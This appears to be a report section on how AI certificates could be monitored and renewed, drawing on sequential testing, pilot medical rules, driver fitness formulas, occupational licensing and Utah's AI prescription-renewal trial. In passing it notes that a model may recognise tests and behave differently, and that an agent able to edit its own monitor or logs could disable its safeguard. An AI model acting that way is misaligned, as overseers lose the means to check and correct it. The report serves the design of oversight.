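Repeated testing makes false alarms likely. If a certifier tests the retailer's agent every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. After a few false alarms, people will probably stop responding. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm solves this, but delays detection of real faults.

Sequential tests let the certifier check the results as often as they like while limiting the risk of a false alarm. Suppose the certificate allows one leak per million conversations, and the certifier wants to know if the rate has risen to one in 100,000. The certifier starts a score at 1 and raises the alarm if it reaches 20. A leak is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so each leak multiplies the score by 10. A conversation without a leak is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the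 score by 0.999991. As long as the true rate is no more than one per million, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

If the agent leaks data in one in 100,000 conversations from the start, the monitor takes about 275,000 conversations on average to raise the alarm, during which the agent leaks data nearly three times. At a million conversations a month, that takes about eight days. At the trial's 10,000 a month, it takes more than two years, so a one-year certificate would usually expire before the monitor raised the alarm.

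A long clean record makes this test slow to react. After a million conversations without a leak, the score has fallen to about 0.0001, and if a fault then appears, the score takes roughly 900,000 conversations to climb back up. The certifier can prevent this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Factories have used this method, called CUSUM, since the 1950s. The delay is then at most about 220,000 conversations on average, however long the agent has behaved well. But the 5% limit no longer holds. Even if the agent meets its target exactly, a false alarm occurs about once every seven million conversations, or every seven months at the national volume. Most certifiers would probably accept unnecessary investigations at that rate in exchange for catching a fault within a week.

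All these delays hold only if someone notices every leak. If the retailer's reviewers read 1,000 out of a million conversations each month, and one in 100,000 contains a leak, they have about a 1% chance per month of seeing one. On average, they would take more than eight years to find the first. An automatic filter that checks every reply, or an easy way for customers to complain, would help far more than a better statistical test.

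The calculations also assume that conversations are independent, but one working trick can cause dozens of leaks in an afternoon. Those leaks would trigger the alarm almost at once if the certifier updates the score daily rather than at the end of the quarter.

### Who can suspend a certificate

Under Article 44, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by the body's deadline. The body has to give reasons, and the provider can appeal. A certification body can also suspend an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the company's products can stay in use because that certificate covers its procedures, not its products.

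When providers assess their own systems, there is no certificate to suspend, so national market surveillance authorities have to act against the system itself, for example by ordering its withdrawal. They may first have to establish that the Act's requirements apply. CERRE notes that a provider can treat a system with a listed use as outside the high-risk rules if it decides the system poses no significant risk, and that the Act has a separate procedure for authorities who disagree.

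Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, access to it, or its recall. No outside body can suspend one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. A critic can dispute a report, but Anthropic decides whether to change anything.

Authorities also depend on developers for much of their information. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must report a serious incident within 2 days if it disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days if it involves a death and 15 days if it involves other serious harm. The period starts when the developer knows, or has reason to suspect, that its model was involved. If the developer takes eight days to notice a harm in the 15-day category, the authorities may hear of it more than three weeks after the fault began.

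Machines that move need a safeguard that responds faster than any authority can, such as the monitor and backup system that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends a similar arrangement and adds that the learned parts should report "unknown" when their inputs fall outside the conditions those parts were designed for, so that later stages don't use a guess as if it were a fact.

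### Continuous assurance

The limit of shortening the interval is continuous assurance, which renews the evidence with every change to the system. Xiaofei Zhao argues in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* that a certification process lasting years is "untenable" for developers who release new models weekly or even daily. Zhao proposes making each safety claim a small file that software can read. The file records the property, the test result, the test conditions and a digital fingerprint of the exact model or dataset. If someone changes the model, its fingerprint no longer matches and the claim no longer applies to it.

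Rules then determine what happens to a claim as developers combine or retrain components. For example, a dataset may come with the claim that a check found no personal information in it. Once a model has trained on that data, Zhao replaces this yes-or-no claim with a measured score for how well the model resists attempts to extract what it memorised. Before each release, software checks the claims against a safety policy and blocks the release if any are missing or too weak. Zhao demonstrated this with a prototype for a system that looks up documents before answering.

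The approach would catch the retailer's problem in month four, because the certificate would not carry over to a model with a different fingerprint. Its weak point is the rules for combining claims. Zhao suggests that when two models vote on an answer, a cautious rule would give the pair the robustness of the weaker one. If one model withstands 80% of attacks and the other 60%, the rule would rate the pair at 60%. But if the pair needs both votes to give the right answer, and no attack fools both models, the pair withstands only 40% of attacks. A certifier therefore still has to test the whole system.

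Frequent checks are also expensive. With the invented figures used earlier, a €50,000 check costs about €85,000 a year if done every seven months and €2.6 million if done every week. Weekly checks are affordable only if they are mostly automatic, but Brecker and colleagues conclude that continuous assessment is possible only to a limited extent. A reasonable compromise is to run automatic tests at every release and have people examine the system less often, particularly for problems the tests don't measure.

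Monitoring detects a failure only once it has happened, so even perfect monitoring cannot prevent the first one. This may be tolerable for the retailer, since two or three leaked addresses are a manageable harm, but not if the first failure could be a model helping someone build a biological weapon. For harms of that size, developers leave safety margins and act on earlier warning signs, such as test scores or blocked attempts.

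Warning signs can make monitoring much faster. If the retailer's filter blocks 100 attempted leaks for every one that gets through, the monitor can count blocked attempts and reach the same conclusion after about 2,750 conversations instead of 275,000. On average, it would do so before a single address had leaked. This depends on the ratio staying the same, but a new trick that gets past the filter produces leaks without any blocked attempts, so the certifier has to count leaks too.

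## Comparison with medical fitness certificates

Doctors have long certified people for roles in which sudden illness could kill others. An airline pilot who passes a medical examination in March may keep flying until the next one is due, so the doctor who signs the certificate is predicting that the pilot will not collapse at the controls in November. The doctor vouches only for the pilot's health, and separate checks cover flying skill.

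How long a pilot's medical certificate lasts depends on the pilot's age and sometimes on whether there is another pilot in the cockpit. In the United States, an airline captain's certificate lasts a year if the captain is under 40 at the examination and six months otherwise. European rules allow a year until the age of 60, but only six months from the age of 40 for a pilot who flies commercial passengers as the only pilot.

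### Aviation's 1% rule

Many aviation authorities consider a pilot unfit if the chance of incapacitation over the next year exceeds 1%. *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) medical manual, derives this limit from a target for the whole airline system. Late in the twentieth century, some countries set a ceiling of one fatal accident per ten million flying hours. They allotted a tenth of that to human failure and a tenth of the human share to illness, which allows one fatal accident from illness per billion hours.

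A year has 8,760 hours, so a pilot with a 1% yearly risk has about a one-in-a-million chance of incapacitation in any given hour. The rule assumes that flights last an hour and that only a tenth of that time, around take-off and landing, is critical. It also assumes that the second pilot fails to recover the aircraft in one critical case in 100. The rate of fatal accidents per hour is then

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹

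which meets the target. This is the risk that one pilot adds. If both pilots are at the 1% limit, the total is two in a billion.

The figure for the second pilot is based on a British airline's simulator study from 1984. The airline simulated more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations at critical moments during routine competency checks. In about 800 of them nothing else went wrong, and the simulated aircraft crashed in one of every 400 of these. The ICAO chapter uses one in 100 because crews in a simulator may be expecting trouble.

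The second pilot makes the operation a thousand times safer in this calculation, so the rule cannot apply to someone who flies paying passengers alone. Some countries do apply the 1% limit to private pilots who fly solo, because they accept more risk on private flights.

### How often pilots become incapacitated

The measured rates are below the limit. A review, *Endogenous Risk Factors of Cardiovascular Diseases (CVDs) in Military Professionals*, reports up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours, or 0.25% a year, and says the rate rises with age. The hourly figure converts to about 0.4% a year by the rule's arithmetic, so the two figures probably don't measure quite the same thing. Both describe pilots whom doctors had already screened, so they can't show how much higher the rate would be without screening.

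Real flights provide only a weak check on the second pilot's contribution. DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher (2005), in *In-flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots*, found 50 medical events among American airline crews in six years. Two led to accidents, neither fatal. The 1% rule assumes that 0.1% of such events end in a fatal accident, but by the 3/n rule, 50 events without one exclude only rates above about 6%. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 events without a fatal accident, or 360 years at that pace.

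A study by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that in-flight medical events were rare but that a heart attack increased the risk of a fatal accident. In its data from 1973 to 2006, heart attacks accounted for half of the fatal accidents that followed medical events, and the fatal accidents involved pilots flying alone.

A medical examination also can't predict most of the illnesses that pilots report. In anonymous surveys of more than 3,000 airline pilots in 1968 and 1988, about 30% said they had been incapacitated during a flight, though only about 4% thought it had directly threatened safety. Three quarters of the cases were stomach or bowel trouble. The ICAO chapter concludes that stricter medical standards alone would not be enough, and recommends that airlines train crews to hand over control and give the two pilots separate meals.

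### Whether 1% is too strict

Transport Canada accepts a yearly risk of 2%, or 5% if the pilot flies with a certified safety co-pilot. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not used the 1% rule when two of its researchers, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), rechecked the rule's assumptions in *Refreshing the “1% Rule” as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level*. They assumed that a typical flight lasts two hours and that 3% of it is critical, instead of 10%. At a 1% yearly risk, they calculate about 3.5 fatal accidents in ten billion hours, roughly a third of what the rule was designed to allow.

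On their figures, a limit of just under 3% would meet the original target. If the second pilot fails only once in 400 cases, as in the simulator, the limit could rise to 11.4%. The limit therefore depends heavily on one number from a study that was almost 40 years old, and Greenhaw and Tvaryanas suggest repeating the study with the airlines. They also question the assumption that the surviving pilot adds no risk during the rest of the flight.

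A 2% limit looks reasonable because it stays within the original target even with the cautious figure for the second pilot. A much higher limit would rely more on the least-supported part of the calculation. TRB's *Determining the acceptable pilot incapacitation rate for FAA class 1 medical certificates* describes an FAA project that will recalculate the limit and recommend adjustments for age.

A fixed numerical limit has some value even if its exact level is debatable. ICAO says a numerical limit reduces the influence of "eminent opinion" and makes decisions more consistent. Frontier developers who replaced numerical safety margins with judgments such as "sufficiently far away" gave up those advantages.

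### The Canadian formula for drivers

Canadian heart specialists use a similar calculation for people who drive after a heart attack or with an irregular heartbeat. The Canadian Cardiovascular Society's *Assessment of the Cardiac Patient for Fitness to Drive and Fly* (2003) gives the yearly risk of harm to other people as

risk of harm = time driving × vehicle factor × yearly risk of incapacitation × chance of a harmful accident

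A commercial driver spends about a quarter of the time at the wheel, and a heavy truck has a vehicle factor of 1. Fewer than 2% of reported cases in which a driver died suddenly or lost consciousness injured or killed anyone else. For a truck driver with a 1% yearly risk of incapacitation, the formula gives

0.25 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000.

A private driver spends about 4% of the time driving. The vehicle factor for a car is 0.28, because trucks are involved in about 2% of all accidents but 7.2% of fatal ones. If the acceptable risk of harm is one in 20,000, the highest acceptable risk of incapacitation for a private driver is about 22%. The same heart condition can therefore disqualify someone from driving a truck but not from driving their own car. For a taxi driver, who spends as much time driving as a trucker but in a lighter vehicle, the limit is about 3.6%.

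The Canadian Cardiovascular Society based its accepted level of one in 20,000 on existing practice rather than on a safety target. Guidelines already let some truck drivers return to work three months after a heart attack, so the society estimated the risk that such a driver posed and took it as the level that Canadians accept. The society called the standard arbitrary in its report. In its 2023 guidelines, it kept the threshold for consistency and acknowledged that its evidence does not show how often drivers with these conditions crash.

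The society also recommends waiting periods after an illness or treatment. In 2003 they included:

| Event | Private driver | Commercial driver |
|---|---|---|
| Major heart attack (ST elevation) | 1 month after leaving hospital | 3 months after leaving hospital |
| New pacemaker | 1 week | 1 month |
| One unexplained faint | 1 week | 12 months |
| Ventricular fibrillation with no reversible cause | 6 months | Disqualified |

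If a medical problem recurs during the waiting period, the period restarts. A certifier could treat an AI system the same way after a serious failure, requiring a longer failure-free trial for more dangerous uses.

A study of people with the most dangerous heart rhythms raises doubts about whether driving restrictions are necessary and whether patients follow them. All the patients had conditions that should have kept them from driving at first, but 57% of those who had driven before were driving again within three months and 78% within six. Their accident rate was 3.4% a year, compared with 7.1% for American drivers in general, and symptoms of a possible rhythm problem preceded only 11% of the accidents. The patients reported their own accidents in anonymous questionnaires and may have driven less than other people, so the study doesn't show that they were safer drivers.

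### Forecasting improvement

US Social Security pays benefits to people who are too ill or disabled to work, and must review from time to time whether they still qualify. It schedules these reviews by predicting recovery. According to the Medicare Rights Center (2020), an advocacy group, the agency reviews a case after 6 to 18 months if it expects medical improvement, three years if improvement is possible, and five to seven years if it doesn't expect improvement. The agency instructs staff not to schedule an "expected" review before benefits could reasonably be expected to end (SSA, 2004).

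*Social Security Disability Programs* (2006), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that about 2.8% of people who had a full medical review between 1999 and 2005 left the programs because they had improved. That average covers all three categories, so it doesn't show how often the agency was right when it expected improvement.

A law firm's summary, *Social Security Proposes Changes to Continuing Disability Reviews*, reports that the agency found similar improvement rates in the "expected" and "possible" categories. The predictions could still be useful, because the two categories are reviewed at different times. If 5% of one group had improved after one year and 5% of the other after three, the first group would be improving about three times as fast. A schedule that matches the review interval to the rate of improvement should find that similar shares of each group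 have improved by their review.

In 2019 the agency proposed a fourth category, with reviews every two years, for people likely to improve. CCD (2020), a coalition of disability organisations, objected to more frequent reviews. The proposal drew 125,552 comments (Federal Register, 2021), and the agency withdrew it.

The share of people who lose benefits also depends on what a reviewer has to prove. In 1981 and 1982, reviewers judged each person afresh, and about 45% of those reviewed lost their benefits. Officials told GAO that this figure was unusually high because the agency had targeted the people it thought least likely to qualify. In 1984 Congress required reviewers to have evidence of medical improvement before ending someone's benefits, with some exceptions. GAO later found that 17 directors of the state offices that conduct reviews wanted a large or very large increase in a person's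 ability to do basic work activities, while 24 considered a moderate increase enough, so two offices could reach opposite decisions about the same recovery.

Recovery doesn't always last. Among people who received only Supplemental Security Income, the program for those with low incomes, about 30% of those who left because they had improved were back on it within eight years. Some may have developed a new illness, so not every return means the reviewer was wrong.

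An AI certifier that followed the logic of the 1984 rule would renew a certificate unless the system had become worse, and so would carry forward any mistake in the first certificate. The disability rules partly avoid this problem by letting the agency end benefits if the earlier decision was wrong, or if a better diagnostic technique shows that the condition is less disabling than doctors had thought. An AI certifier needs similar grounds for withdrawing a certificate when a new test reveals an old fault in an unchanged system.

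### Small groups and unreported symptoms

Doctors have much less evidence when a condition is rare. *Aeromedical decision-making for asymptomatic cerebral cavernous malformations in military pilots* describes 22 military pilots with clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain but no symptoms. A team of specialists grounded 11 of them and let the other 11 fly with yearly checks, judging their risk to be close to zero. The pilots allowed to fly did so safely for an average of 34 months.

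That comes to about 31 pilot-years without an incapacitation, which by the 3/n rule excludes only a yearly risk above about 10%. This record is too short to show that these pilots meet the 1% rule, although the specialists had other evidence, including the position of each lesion. The study also cannot show whether the team was right to ground the other 11, because they did not fly. An AI certifier who never lets a rejected system run has the same difficulty finding out whether the requirements are too strict.

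A doctor depends on what the patient reports, and the patient may hide symptoms to protect a career. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, an anonymous survey of 1,220 pilots, 28.3% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. More than half said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that their careers would not suffer. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that pilots' unreported health problems were related to at least 5% of fatal accidents in American private and other non-airline flying in 2015.

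AI developers have a similar reason to stay silent about a near miss if reporting it could lose them a certificate. They might report more near misses to the certifier if a rule protected them from punishment for prompt reports, though the rule would have to exclude developers who knowingly leave a dangerous fault in place. Even with such a rule, a developer may have nothing to report if the model recognises a test and changes its behaviour.

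### Copies of one model share their faults

One driver's heart attack doesn't make another's more likely. If 100,000 truck drivers each have a 1% yearly risk of incapacitation, about 1,000 will be incapacitated during the year, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. The Canadian formula predicts about five harmful accidents.

Now suppose 100,000 trucks run the same driving software, and there is a 1% chance that a fault will disable it in all of them at once during the year. The expected number of harmful accidents is still five, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of about 500 on one day. A limit on the average risk per truck would not distinguish the two fleets, so the certifier also needs a limit on how much harm a single fault can do. An operator could meet this second limit by running different software on part of the fleet or by introducing each update in stages.

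Shared faults also weaken the second safeguard. In the 1% rule, let s be the share of incapacitations that disable both pilots at once. The accident rate per hour becomes

10⁻⁷ × [s + (1 − s) × 0.01]

If s is zero, the rate is the familiar one in a billion. If s is 1%, the rate doubles, and if s is 10%, it is about eleven times as high. Airlines keep s low by serving the pilots different meals. Two copies of a language model have the same weights, so a message that makes one fail will often make the other fail too. If the retailer's supplier uses a second copy of the agent's model to check replies for leaks, s may be large.

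A failure can also disable a safeguard that would otherwise have worked. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 crashed the aircraft and killed everyone on board. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* says he may have locked the captain out of the cockpit, and reports evidence that he had a psychotic depressive episode that began the year before. The 1% rule depends on the other pilot being able to reach the controls. An AI agent that can edit its own monitor or the monitor's logs could likewise disable the protection its certificate relies on.

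The rule also assumes that incapacitations strike at random during a flight, so it treats only a tenth of them as dangerous. That assumption fails when someone is attacking the system, because a fraudster can choose the moment when a trick will do the most damage. This would remove the tenfold reduction.

Shared software has advantages too. A doctor learns almost nothing about one driver's heart from another driver's collapse, but one truck's software failure may reveal a fault in all 100,000 trucks. If they don't all fail at once, the developer can stop the fleet after the first few accidents and repair every copy. Safe driving by any truck is also evidence about the others, as long as they run the same version in similar conditions.

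### Too few comparable models

A doctor who assesses a 50-year-old after a common kind of heart attack can look at what happened to thousands of similar patients. The doctor would need about 300 patient-years without an incapacitation to support a yearly risk below 1% from those records alone, and a large hospital could collect them within a year. If a developer has released ten models and each has run for a year without a catastrophe, the certifier can rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%, even when treating the ten as a fair sample of the developer's models. The next model may also have abilities that none of the ten had.

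This shortage affects estimates of faults in a model as a whole. For frequent, separate failures, such as wrong answers to billing questions, a single model can produce more data in a day than a doctor sees in a career.

People also change more slowly than AI systems. A pilot's medical risk usually rises gradually with age, which is why a certificate can last six or twelve months. A developer could replace an AI system's model within that time without telling the certifier. Pilots do sometimes fall ill suddenly, but doctors know roughly how often this happens at each age. Certifiers have no comparable data on how often an update makes a model unsafe.

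### What certifiers can borrow

Aviation's method of working backwards from a target still applies. Suppose the retailer will accept one leak per million conversations, and its filter misses one attempted leak in 100. The agent may then attempt a leak in at most one of 10,000 conversations. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 conversations without an attempt would support that rate, and collecting them would take three months at the trial's volume. Testing the one-in-a-million target directly would take 25 years. The filter needs its own test, and blocking all of 300 representative attempts would support a miss rate of at most one in 100. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the certifier can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

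The saving shrinks if the two safeguards share a weakness. If a tenth of attempted leaks come from tricks that also fool the filter, the filter misses about 11% of attempts. The agent must then attempt a leak no more than once in about 109,000 conversations, and testing for that takes nearly three years. Access controls in the retailer's database make a better second safeguard than another language model, because they are unlikely to share the agent's weaknesses.

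How long the certificate lasts can depend on how much harm a failure in the role could do, as it does for pilots who fly alone. A supplier might get a one-year certificate for an agent if a person approves its refunds, but a three-month certificate if the same agent works unsupervised.

Pilots assess their own fitness to fly between medical examinations. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* describes a checklist that they go through before a flight, covering illness, medication, stress, alcohol, fatigue and eating. The retailer's software could run a similar check each morning to confirm that the model version and database permissions match the certificate and that the filter is working.

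The simulator study is also worth copying. The airline staged failures during routine checks and learned how well the second pilot worked as a safeguard. The retailer could plant replies containing the addresses of invented customers among the replies that its filter and reviewers examine, and count how many they catch. Reviewers may be more alert if they know about the exercise, and invented leaks may be easier to spot than real ones. The ICAO chapter allowed for such effects by assuming that real crews fail four times as often as crews in the simulator, and the retailer should make a similar allowance.

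## Comparison with occupational licences

A doctor who examines a pilot predicts only that the pilot will stay healthy enough to fly. A body that licenses doctors or electricians forecasts how well someone will do a whole range of work, often over decades. A doctor who qualifies at 28 may still be practising at 65, prescribing drugs that did not exist when she took her examinations. Licensing bodies rely at first on an examination and a period of supervised practice, and afterwards on the holder's record of complaints.

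### What an examination predicts

Canada introduced a clinical skills examination for doctors in 1993. Candidates work through 20 cases with people trained to act as patients, while examiners score how they gather information, communicate and solve problems. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) compared scores on this examination and an earlier written one with later complaints. The study followed all 3,424 doctors who took the clinical examination between 1993 and 1996 and later practised in Ontario or Quebec. The follow-up ran until 2005 and covered each doctor's first 2 to 12 years in practice.

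Regulators upheld 696 complaints, and 17.1% of the doctors had at least one. Some parts of the examinations predicted complaints much better than others:

| Part of the examinations | Change in the rate of upheld complaints when the score is two standard deviations lower |
|---|---|
| Clinical decisions (written) | +51% |
| Communication (with acted patients) | +38% |
| Multiple-choice questions (written) | +25% |
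| Problem solving (with acted patients) | +2%, within chance |
| Gathering information (with acted patients) | −2%, within chance |

Tamblyn and colleagues' explanation for the top row is that the people who wrote the questions on clinical decisions deliberately chose the points in a case where doctors tend to make mistakes that harm patients. A certifier can likewise test an AI system where it tends to make harmful mistakes, instead of sampling evenly from everything it might have learned.

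The scores predict complaints better for groups than for individual doctors. The quarter of doctors with the lowest communication scores had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for the highest quarter. But the 853 doctors in the lowest quarter had 236 upheld complaints in total, so at least 72% of them had none. Upheld complaints also varied more with the kind of work than with the score. After adjustment for other differences, surgeons had 2.4 times as many as doctors in medical specialties, while the lowest quarter on communication had 1.5 times as many as the highest.

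Complaints are an imperfect measure of harm, and none of the 696 led to the immediate loss of a licence. The study also can't show how people who fail the examination would have practised, because nearly all the doctors in it had passed, some at a second attempt. But the score is noisy because only three or four of the 20 cases tested communication, so the true relationship is probably stronger than the 38% the study found.

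### Supervised practice and the record

Supervisors see far more of a trainee's work than an examiner does in a day. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) covers 9,340 American doctors whose supervisors had rated them during their last year of training. Doctors rated below the graduation target for professionalism and communication were more likely to receive complaints in their first year of unsupervised practice.

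Once a doctor has practised for some years, the regulator can use the doctor's record to assess future risk. *Risk identification and prediction of complaints and misconduct against health practitioners* cites research in which a small proportion of practitioners accounted for up to half of all claims. In *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, Spittal, Bismark and Studdert (2019) used Australian data on 715,415 practitioners to build an algorithm that identifies those likely to attract complaints. This approach needs a long record of the same practitioner, and an AI model that is frequently replaced never builds up such a record.

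### Skill loss and recertification

People lose skills they don't use. Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled earlier experiments and found that after more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than they had just after training. Most doctors keep practising, but their knowledge can become outdated. Choudhry and colleagues (2005) reviewed 62 studies of doctors' performance, and in about half of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure.

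Practice seems to offer doctors some protection against declining performance as they age. Tsugawa and colleagues (2017) compared deaths within 30 days among older Americans treated by hospital doctors of different ages. The death rate was 10.8% for patients of doctors under 40 and 12.1% for patients of doctors aged 60 or over. Among doctors who treated many patients, the doctor's age made no clear difference to the death rate.

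There is little evidence that making doctors requalify helps patients. The American Board of Internal Medicine issued certificates for life until 1990 and ten-year certificates after that, and two 2014 studies in the medical journal *JAMA* compared doctors with each kind. Gray and colleagues studied doctors who had first certified just before and just after the change. The requirement to recertify made no significant difference to hospital admissions that good outpatient care can prevent, although the cost of care rose about 2.5% less among patients of the doctors who had to recertify. Hayes and colleagues studied 105 doctors at four hospitals for military veterans and found no significant differences between the groups on ten measures of care, such as control of blood pressure.

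Testing could still have some benefit despite these results. Only 34 of the doctors in the Hayes study had lifetime certificates, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Gray and colleagues studied the effect of imposing a requirement, and doctors may keep up to date without one. But if an examination every ten years greatly improved care, the studies should have found a clearer difference.

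When the board expanded its requirements in 2014, many doctors protested that the work was expensive and had little to do with their patients. The board apologised the following year and suspended parts of the programme. Since 2022 its doctors have been able to answer up to 30 questions a quarter instead of taking the long examination. Supporters of continuing assessment argue that doctors are poor judges of the gaps in their own knowledge. Critics want evidence that patients benefit before the board requires anyone to take part.

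A language model with fixed weights doesn't forget, so it would score about the same on the same examination ten years later. Its answers become wrong because medicine changes, and a certifier will notice only by asking about guidelines that changed after the model was trained. Asking 30 new questions a quarter would cost almost nothing. The certifier also has to repeat the old questions after every update to the model.

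### Why the forecast works for people

An examination covers a tiny part of a doctor's work, so it supports a forecast only if people who do well on the tested part also tend to do well on the rest. Even among doctors this holds only loosely. In the Canadian study, the correlation between the written examination and the communication score was 0.14, or 0.23 after correction for measurement error in both. Licensing bodies also test communication separately and require years of medical school.

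The connection between examination scores and practice is even weaker for a language model, which can learn to answer examination questions without learning to deal with patients. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When chatbots were given the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources. Users left out important details, and the chatbots often failed to ask about them. A high examination score would not have revealed this problem. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

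Supervised practice carries over to AI better than the examination does, because the supervisor sees the system deal with real patients. The forecast still depends on the system behaving the same way once supervision ends. Trainees usually can't tell which of their notes someone will read later, but a model may recognise when a doctor is checking its work.

The threat of losing a licence gives a doctor, who has a career to protect, a reason to be careful with every patient, even when no examiner or supervisor is watching. A model has no career, so the threat has to influence its developer, who can respond with better tests and monitoring but isn't present at each consultation. A doctor who is struck off can't return as a new person, but a developer can retrain a model and submit it under a new name, so the regulator would need to keep a record of the developer as well as the model. A regulator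 might also hesitate to revoke a model's licence because doing so would stop the service for every patient at once.

### Proposals to license clinical AI

The FDA regulates medical software as a device. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) notes that the agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks. A general-purpose model can interpret laboratory results, adjust doses and advise on chronic illness, and nobody can list all of its uses in advance. Bressman and colleagues propose licensing such systems much as states license practitioners. They think independent practice may still be too ambitious, although a bill before Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe without human approval.

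Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarises how a regulator could discipline a licensed AI system. The regulator could require a repair or additional guardrails, or suspend or revoke the licence, and would keep a public database of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for mistakes under a restricted licence or in riskier tasks. Liability would move to the developer as the system gained autonomy, which would give the developer a reason to be careful when doctors no longer check each case.

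*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the shortage of doctors creates an urgent demand for systems that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each one. The Cicero Institute, an American think tank, has published a model bill, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), that sets out three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy. A new state board would have to decide on each complete application within 90 days.

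The bill would also require a two-thirds majority of the board for any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market. Just over a third of the board could therefore block a new restriction on a class of systems, even if monitoring showed that those systems were failing.

In an editorial published alongside the Bressman proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call it a clever thought experiment and see value in oversight that can adapt as models change. But they doubt that regulators have the necessary expertise, and they ask who would be responsible. Assigning responsibility is harder for AI than for doctors because a hospital's system may combine one company's model with another's software and the hospital's own instructions, and a fault may come from the combination. The law can name a responsible company in advance, but that company will accept the role only if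 it can control or insure against what the other parties do.

### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah has been testing a version of the idea since around the start of 2026, when it began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system then checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

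The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lasts 12 months and states that Utah does not endorse or approve the technology. It is therefore closer to a learner's permit than to a certificate: the state agrees not to enforce certain licensing laws while the company gathers evidence. Either side can end it at any time. Human review decreases in three stages:

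1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly, and a doctor reviews each one afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. This was weak evidence about renewals, because deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. In the first five months of the trial, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, a lower rate than in the study, and wanted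 more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest.

For roughly six or seven of every 100 requests, the system would have renewed a prescription when a doctor wanted more information first. Those patients would not necessarily have come to harm. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no serious safety incidents in about three months and rates the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. It also reports that outside testers found weaknesses a hostile user might exploit, and that there was little firm evidence of benefit yet.

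The 91% may still be too favourable. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the system had collected. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might not know anything was missing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes the small sample and reports that the state has started an independent review. A reviewer with the patient's full medical record could catch omissions that Doctronic's doctors could not.

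### How much the review stages can show

Suppose the system makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 renewals, and each patient requests one renewal. The chance of at least one such error is only 22% in the first 250 renewals and 71% in the first 1,250. In the third stage, if doctors review 5% of renewals, an average of about 20 patients will receive a dangerous renewal before a doctor reviews one. That is acceptable for an antihistamine but not for a drug with which a single mistake can kill.

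The original list has 192 drugs, so 1,250 patients average six or seven per drug, and common drugs will account for most of them. The list includes flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat that few of those patients are likely to take. Under the agreement, doctors review prescriptions for the first 250 patients overall. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a stricter rule, under which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The list has nine classes, so that rule would require 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before the system worked alone in all of them.

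The agreement's description of the stages also lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree, but gives no score the system must reach. Utah was more specific in October 2026, when it announced three more trials. One lets the company Nolla Health issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. To move to the next stage, Nolla's system must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and must not miss a single patient who should not have the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

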